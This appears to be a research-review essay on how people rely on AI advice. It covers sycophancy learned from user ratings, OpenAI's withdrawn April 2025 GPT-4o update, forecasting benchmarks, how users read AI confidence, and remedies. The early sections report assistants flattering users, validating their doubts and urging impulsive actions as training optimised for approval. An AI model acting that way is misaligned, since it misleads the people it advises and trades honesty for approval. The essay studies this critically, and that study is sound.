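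A better test would use factual questions that people often get wrong. Researchers could vary whether the assistant corrects the user and, separately, how warmly it speaks, then collect ratings before and after revealing the answers. If people rated a polite correction badly at first and well afterwards, the low rating would have come from not knowing who was right.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic. Developers who try to make an accurate assistant more likeable would therefore need to check that it still corrects its users.

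### From user ratings to training

Developers train assistants on user ratings, so the ratings matter beyond the conversation. In one common method, people compare or rate answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

Training can turn users' slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency in the assistant. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 60% of answers that agree with them and 57% of equally useful answers that don't. An assistant trained only to maximise approval would learn to agree every time. Users would then rate the new assistant's answers, and the developer could use those ratings in the next round of training.

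Researchers had noticed this risk before it caused a public failure. Naveed and Fain cite *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), as evidence that people's recorded preferences can favour answers that agree with the user even when they are no more truthful.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its changes had weakened the main signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check".

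Evidence of users' approval had helped to create the problem, and it also helped to hide it in tests before the release. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well in A/B tests, which compare how different users react to different versions of a product.

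In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to refine its training methods and its standing instructions to the model to reduce sycophancy. OpenAI's own account of its mistake does not establish how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up data alone, because the update combined several changes.

Naveed and Fain's users liked the more sycophantic versions no better than the default, but ratings could still push an assistant beyond its default level of agreement. The default model had already gone through its developer's training, which may have included users' ratings. A company with hundreds of millions of users can also detect and train on differences far too small to show up among 200 people.

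Users' complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the update, so approval in a test does not guarantee approval later. People may tire of flattery, or may object once others point it out. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that people tired of it over three weeks, when those with the sycophantic assistant felt increasingly understood. Their assistant may have been less extreme than the withdrawn version of GPT-4o, and nobody told participants how it worked.

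Sycophancy has persisted since the update. Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini, a later OpenAI model, but without the same test on GPT-4o, their results can't show whether the problem has become smaller. Ibrahim and colleagues also describe an analysis by Shen and colleagues of how people ask Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for personal guidance. The analysis covered tens of thousands of conversations and found sycophancy most often in relationship advice. It also found that users can push an assistant towards validating them, so better training may have to withstand pressure from users as well as from the ratings.

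Developers could give more weight to ratings users give after seeing how the advice turned out. That would work for a spreadsheet formula but not for a pension forecast, which users can rate now only on how clear and encouraging it is.

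## Relying on AI forecasts and recommendations

A pension forecast takes decades to check, but AI systems also forecast elections, prices and other outcomes that are known within weeks or months. Anyone can then score those forecasts against the results.

### Scoring a forecaster

A single outcome is weak evidence about a probability forecast, so users have to judge a forecaster by many outcomes. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for the other probabilities the forecaster uses. This differs from calibrated reliance, which is a property of the person using the forecasts.

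The most common measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the Brier score. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and p is the probability that the forecaster gave it:

Brier score = average of (p − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose that seven of ten events happen. A forecaster who said 70% every time missed by 0.3 on seven of them and by 0.7 on three, while one who said 95% every time missed by 0.05 on seven and by 0.95 on three:

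always 70%: (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21

always 95%: (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95²) / 10 ≈ 0.27

The more confident forecaster is worse, and would have done better by saying 50% every time. This result comes from squaring the misses. Without squaring, the average miss is 0.42 for the first forecaster and 0.32 for the second, so a user who compared these averages would pick the overconfident one.

Calibrated forecasters can still differ in skill. If 70 of 100 events happen, someone who says 70% every time is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Suppose another forecaster says 90% for 50 of the events, 45 of which happen, and 50% for the other 50, 25 of which happen. She is also calibrated, but she scores 0.17 because she can partly tell which events are more likely.

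Scores are comparable only when the questions are equally hard. A calibrated forecaster who answers only questions where 95% is the right forecast will score about 0.05, even if those questions take little skill to answer.

### How long a record needs to be

Chance has a large effect on short records. Suppose one adviser is right 70% of the time and another 60% of the time, and each answers 20 separate yes-or-no questions. The worse adviser has about a 20% chance of finishing ahead and about a 10% chance of tying.

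To distinguish the two reliably, a researcher needs about 356 resolved questions for each. This figure assumes a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 356

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detecting the difference, and 0.65 is the average of the two accuracies. A user who checked one answer a week from each adviser would need nearly seven years. Giving both advisers the same questions can help, because neither gets an easier set. If exactly one of them is right on 20% of the questions, about 155 questions are enough.

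A user who must choose between two advisers today doesn't need that much certainty. If she knows nothing else about them, she should pick whichever is ahead after 20 questions, which will be the better one about 77% of the time.

Picking the best of many records is riskier. If 30 advisers guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions, there is about a 28% chance that at least one gets nine or more right. Success stories about AI forecasting have the same problem. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on future events. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and a reader who hears about it because it was so large can't tell how much was luck.

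### How AI forecasters compare with people

ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reports that superforecasters still led every AI model in autumn 2025, with a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.081 after an adjustment for difficulty. The institute waits 50 days before ranking a new model because shorter records are unreliable. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the same results on a scale where higher is better, with 100% for a perfect forecast and 50% for an uninformed guess.

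By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The test found no clear difference, which does not prove that the two were equal. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

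The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the AI systems have since answered different questions, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for question difficulty. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's code, reports that the human record includes only 57 resolved questions from prediction markets and similar platforms, and that these carry as much total weight as 521 questions generated from databases. Each market question therefore counts about nine times as much as a database question.

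Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a "frozen human baseline" cannot show whether humans or AI systems would forecast better today. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports one superforecaster's worry that, with several AI systems taking the test every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

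Live tournaments avoid the old baseline because people and AI systems forecast the same events at the same time. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal cup on the forecasting platform Metaculus for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935), compared with 1.25 points in the spring and 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way, so either team could be somewhat better, but the professionals no longer have the large lead they had in 2025.

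These results are for the best bots. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, and four professionals individually beat every bot. Ordinary chatbots are also weaker than specialised forecasting systems, though *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an autumn 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the gap at only about six months of progress.

Astral Codex Ten also lists kinds of questions on which AI forecasters are still unproven. One is conditional questions, about what will happen if something else does. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Another is long-term forecasts, which researchers rarely test because they would have to wait decades for the results. The woman planning her retirement has a question that is both conditional and long-term, since she wants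 to know how long her money will last if she stops work at 62. An AI system that predicts next month's events as well as a superforecaster may still answer her question poorly.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, suggests that AI systems should do well on questions that need a lot of research. In half an hour, they can do analysis that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He also finds that they are sometimes overconfident and make mistakes in probability.

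### Why people reject accurate forecasts

A good record does not always persuade people. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) offer an explanation in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity to Forecasting Error*. Diminishing sensitivity means that people care more about the difference between a perfect forecast and a small miss than about an equal difference between two large misses. They may then prefer a forecaster who is sometimes almost exactly right to one who is more accurate on average.

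For example, suppose a user's disappointment grows with the square root of the error. An algorithm that always misses by 10 points causes a disappointment of √10, or about 3.2. A person who misses by 1 point half the time and by 25 points the other half has a larger average error, 13 points, but causes an average disappointment of only (1 + 5) / 2 = 3, so the user would choose the person. The Brier score squares each error, which gives large misses disproportionate weight, so a user like this will often rank forecasters differently than the Brier score would.

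Her preference would make sense in a contest that rewards only near-perfect guesses, but it makes less sense for a pension, where one large error could do more harm than many small ones.

Not all evidence supports this explanation. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, a representative survey, found no sign of diminishing sensitivity in how many errors people would accept from algorithms. For some kinds of error, such as overlooking suitable job applicants, people accepted fewer from an algorithm than from a human expert. But the survey measured how often people would accept an algorithm being wrong, while Dietvorst and Bharti's explanation concerns how far its forecasts miss.

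### How users read confidence

Stated confidence could help users tell which of an adviser's answers to believe, but chatbots often give no probability, so users have to infer one from the wording.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judge whether a language model's answers are correct. Their 301 participants read a model's answers to exam or trivia questions, with its explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers also measured the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer, but never showed it to participants.

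When one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, the model's internal confidence is higher for the right one about 75–78% of the time. Participants who read the model's usual explanations were more confident in the right one only 59–60% of the time, where chance is 50%. The models' internal confidence therefore contained information about their reliability that their explanations did not convey. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which internal confidence varied widely.

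Participants also overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers. Some of this overestimation may have been reasonable, since the same method of choosing questions included an unusually large share on which the models were unsure. The selection method does not explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers began explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and participants were more confident when the wording expressed more certainty. Longer explanations also made participants more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% on the same measure with long explanations and 57% when the model gave no reasons.

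The researchers had assigned these phrases regardless of how confident the model was. In the cases where the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants judged the reliability of its answers better, but they answered the exam questions no more accurately. Across the exam experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful does little to help someone who has no better answer and can't look one up.

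The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all long out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but people may still take length as a sign of accuracy.

#### Learning to correct an AI's confidence

Users can learn to adjust for an AI system's overconfidence or underconfidence. In a March 2026 experiment reported in *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers showed 200 people moving dots in two colours, then an AI's answer about which colour had more dots and its stated confidence in that answer. Participants judged whether the AI was right, then immediately found out. Both colours had the same number of dots, so the only useful clue was the AI's confidence. The AI was right half the time, and each participant saw one of four versions.

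| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgements in first 10 rounds | Correct judgements in last 10 of 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither too high nor too low | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which a user converts the AI's stated confidence, c, into her own estimate of the chance that it is right, v:

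log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c / (1 − c)]

Here b is the user's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly she responds to its confidence. At the start, b averaged 0.60, so participants took a stated confidence of 50% to mean a 65% chance that the AI was right. After each round, b and w change in proportion to how wrong v was. With the average starting values, a user gives the AI an 89% chance of being right when it states 90%. If it is then wrong, her estimate falls to about 82% the next time it states 90%, given the learning rates for the overconfident version. By the end, participants with the overconfident AI took a stated 50% to mean only about a 13% chance that it was right.

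Participants found the reversed version much harder. By the last 20 rounds, 44% of those who saw it were still right at most 60% of the time, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. Few real systems are more confident when they are wrong, but the result suggests that some people struggle to stop assuming that a confident adviser is a good one.

Conditions for learning were unusually good because a perfect learner could have used the AI's confidence to be right 97% of the time, and feedback came after every answer. A chatbot's confidence is less informative, and an update to the model can change what a given level of confidence means.

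#### Showing uncertainty in more detail

Developers can show how uncertain an AI is about a whole answer, each step of its reasoning or individual words. In May 2026, Villavicencio and colleagues compared these methods on hard medical questions, half of which the AI had answered wrongly. Of the three, only the word-level method, which shaded uncertain words, made people agree with the AI more often.

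The display for reasoning steps showed the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own uncertainty. People who saw it were less confident in their own answers than people who saw no uncertainty, yet they checked less, searching the web on about 25% of questions instead of 34% and following fewer links. Perhaps the diagram made the answer look as though someone had already examined it.

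None of the displays made participants' answers more accurate. In every group, about 62–66% of answers were right, and people agreed with roughly half of the AI's wrong answers. Checking less did not measurably reduce accuracy, but checking did not seem to help much either. One participant who reported careful web searches got only half of the questions right.

### Remedies and how well they work

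Outcome feedback has the best experimental support as a way to help people judge advice. Li and Steyvers' participants learned from it how to interpret an AI's confidence, and Jones and colleagues' students learned to rely more on accurate advisers than inaccurate ones. But Hanaki and colleagues' participants kept overpaying for share-price forecasts despite getting feedback after every round.

Participants in those three experiments had little reason to prefer one answer, except perhaps to see their own first answer confirmed, so the experiments do not show whether feedback works when it contradicts a conclusion people prefer. Hemesath and Tepe's results give some reason to doubt that it does, because people often misread tables of an AI system's results when the correct reading went against their attitudes to AI.

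Researchers could test whether feedback on an AI's earlier forecasts reduces the effect of people's wishes on their trust in a new one. They could randomly give people a financial stake in either a rise or a fall in a share price, give some people in each group feedback, and then show everyone the same AI forecast. If the two groups' trust in the forecast differed less among people who received feedback than among those who did not, feedback would have reduced the effect of their wishes.

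#### Answering first

Users can also write down their own answer, without sharing it, before they see the AI's. A sycophantic assistant then cannot repeat it back to them, and the written record keeps them from later persuading themselves that they had agreed with the AI all along.

Answering before seeing the advice does not prevent overreliance. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, students answered first and still adopted many wrong answers. Answering first may also encourage underreliance by making people attached to their first answer. Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiment also answered first, and they gave good advice too little weight. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so neither shows whether answering first made reliance better or worse.

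Thaler's participants stated their best guess before they saw each message, and still gave more credibility to messages that favoured their party. This is some evidence that making a guess first does not remove people's bias toward conclusions they prefer, though it might reduce it.

#### Deciding in advance what would be convincing

Another remedy is for the user to set her standard of evidence before she knows the conclusion. The woman planning her retirement could decide to accept a forecast only if it allows for inflation, includes a period of poor investment returns and gives at least a 90% chance that her money will last until she is 95. She would then apply the same checks whether the assistant told her to retire or keep working.

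Kunda described how people look harder for flaws in conclusions they dislike, and a list made in advance leaves them less room to do so. But Kunda's caffeine study, Ditto and Lopez's saliva test and Thaler's experiments did not include this remedy, so they support it only indirectly.

The standard can still be higher for retiring than for working another year, since retiring too early would be the worse mistake. Setting the standard in advance helps stop her from lowering it once she sees a forecast she likes, but she could still choose an easy standard because she hopes to retire, or ignore the one she chose.

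#### Explaining the advice

Explanations might help users spot an AI system's mistakes by showing why it recommends something. Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) tested this in personnel selection in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*. Across five experiments, 1,403 students and human-resources employees decided whether applicants were suitable for a management job. Each participant read 16 CVs, half of them from suitable applicants. Most participants also saw advice, which was right 75% of the time.

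Three of the experiments, all with students, included explanations. In two, the system highlighted the words in the CV that had most affected its recommendation. The first of these gave students 60 seconds per CV, and the second set no time limit. In the third experiment, coloured bars showed how fully the applicant met each requirement, so a user could notice, for example, that the system had rejected someone who met all of them.

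| Type of explanation | Correct decisions without advice | With AI advice | With AI advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words, 60 seconds | 70.6% | 73.7% | 74.4% |
| Highlighted words, no time limit | 72.7% | 72.8% | 73.6% |
| Bars for each requirement | 72.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% |

Explanations did not significantly improve decisions in any of these experiments. In all three, participants were right in 77–78% of cases when the advice was right and in 61–63% when it was wrong. They did worse with wrong advice than with no advice. The bars also made people more confident in their decisions when the advice was wrong.

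Participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had followed all the advice, slightly more often than any group in the table was. They therefore relied too much on wrong advice and too little on right advice, and the explanations did not help them tell the two apart.

Participants in Cecil and colleagues' experiments had no stake in which applicants were suitable, so the experiments don't show how explanations affect people who prefer a particular conclusion. If Kunda is right that people need plausible grounds for rejecting what they dislike, a detailed explanation could make them more likely to reject unwelcome advice by giving them more to object to.

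#### Warnings during use

An AI system could also warn users when they seem to trust it too much. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that estimates a user's trust, mainly from whether the user accepts its answers, and compares it with an estimate of how trustworthy the system is. A large gap triggers a warning and a further response from the chatbot. In 15 sessions, the chatbot made corrections in six cases of excessive trust, and they narrowed the gap in all six.

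This is very weak evidence that the method works, because there was no comparison group and the researchers were testing the design, not its effect on users. In the trial, the system also based its first estimate of its own trustworthiness on a general benchmark, which may be a poor guide to how reliable it is on the user's legal, financial or hiring question.

### Personal advice without a score

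*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial of personal advice, which users can rarely check against a right answer. Most of the 2,302 participants in the UK spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

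Part of that figure may reflect how people answer such questions, or how easy the advice was to follow, since 59.5% of the control group also said they had followed advice from their chat. Nobody checked whether participants had done what they reported. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user raised the rate slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

Among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, and the rate did not clearly depend on how much was at stake. Luettgau and colleagues see this as a possible sign that people misjudge the limits of AI. But if the advice was equally good whether the stakes were high or low, people had no reason to follow it less often when the stakes were high, though they did have more reason to check it first.

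Participants were more likely to follow advice that they had rated as surprising, which counts against a simple preference for advice that fits their beliefs. Sycophancy overall had no clear link with whether people followed advice, but in an exploratory analysis, they followed it more often when the chatbot had flattered them. These are correlations, and a person's way of talking may have affected both the chatbot's answers and what the person did afterwards.

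People who discussed a personal matter felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than a control group who chatted about hobbies, and there was no clear difference in well-being at the follow-up. The advice may still have been good, since advice about a health problem or a career may take longer than three weeks to help, and some advice, such as to see a doctor, may be worth following even if it makes nobody happier. The researchers also filtered out potentially harmful messages, so ordinary chatbots may carry more risk.

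When people rated on a five-point scale whether the advice had made them feel better, those who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher than those who had not. The difference was just as large in the control group, where the advice was about hobbies. A user who knew only her own experience might have concluded that the chatbot's advice had solved her problem, even though she might have felt just as much better after following its advice about a hobby.
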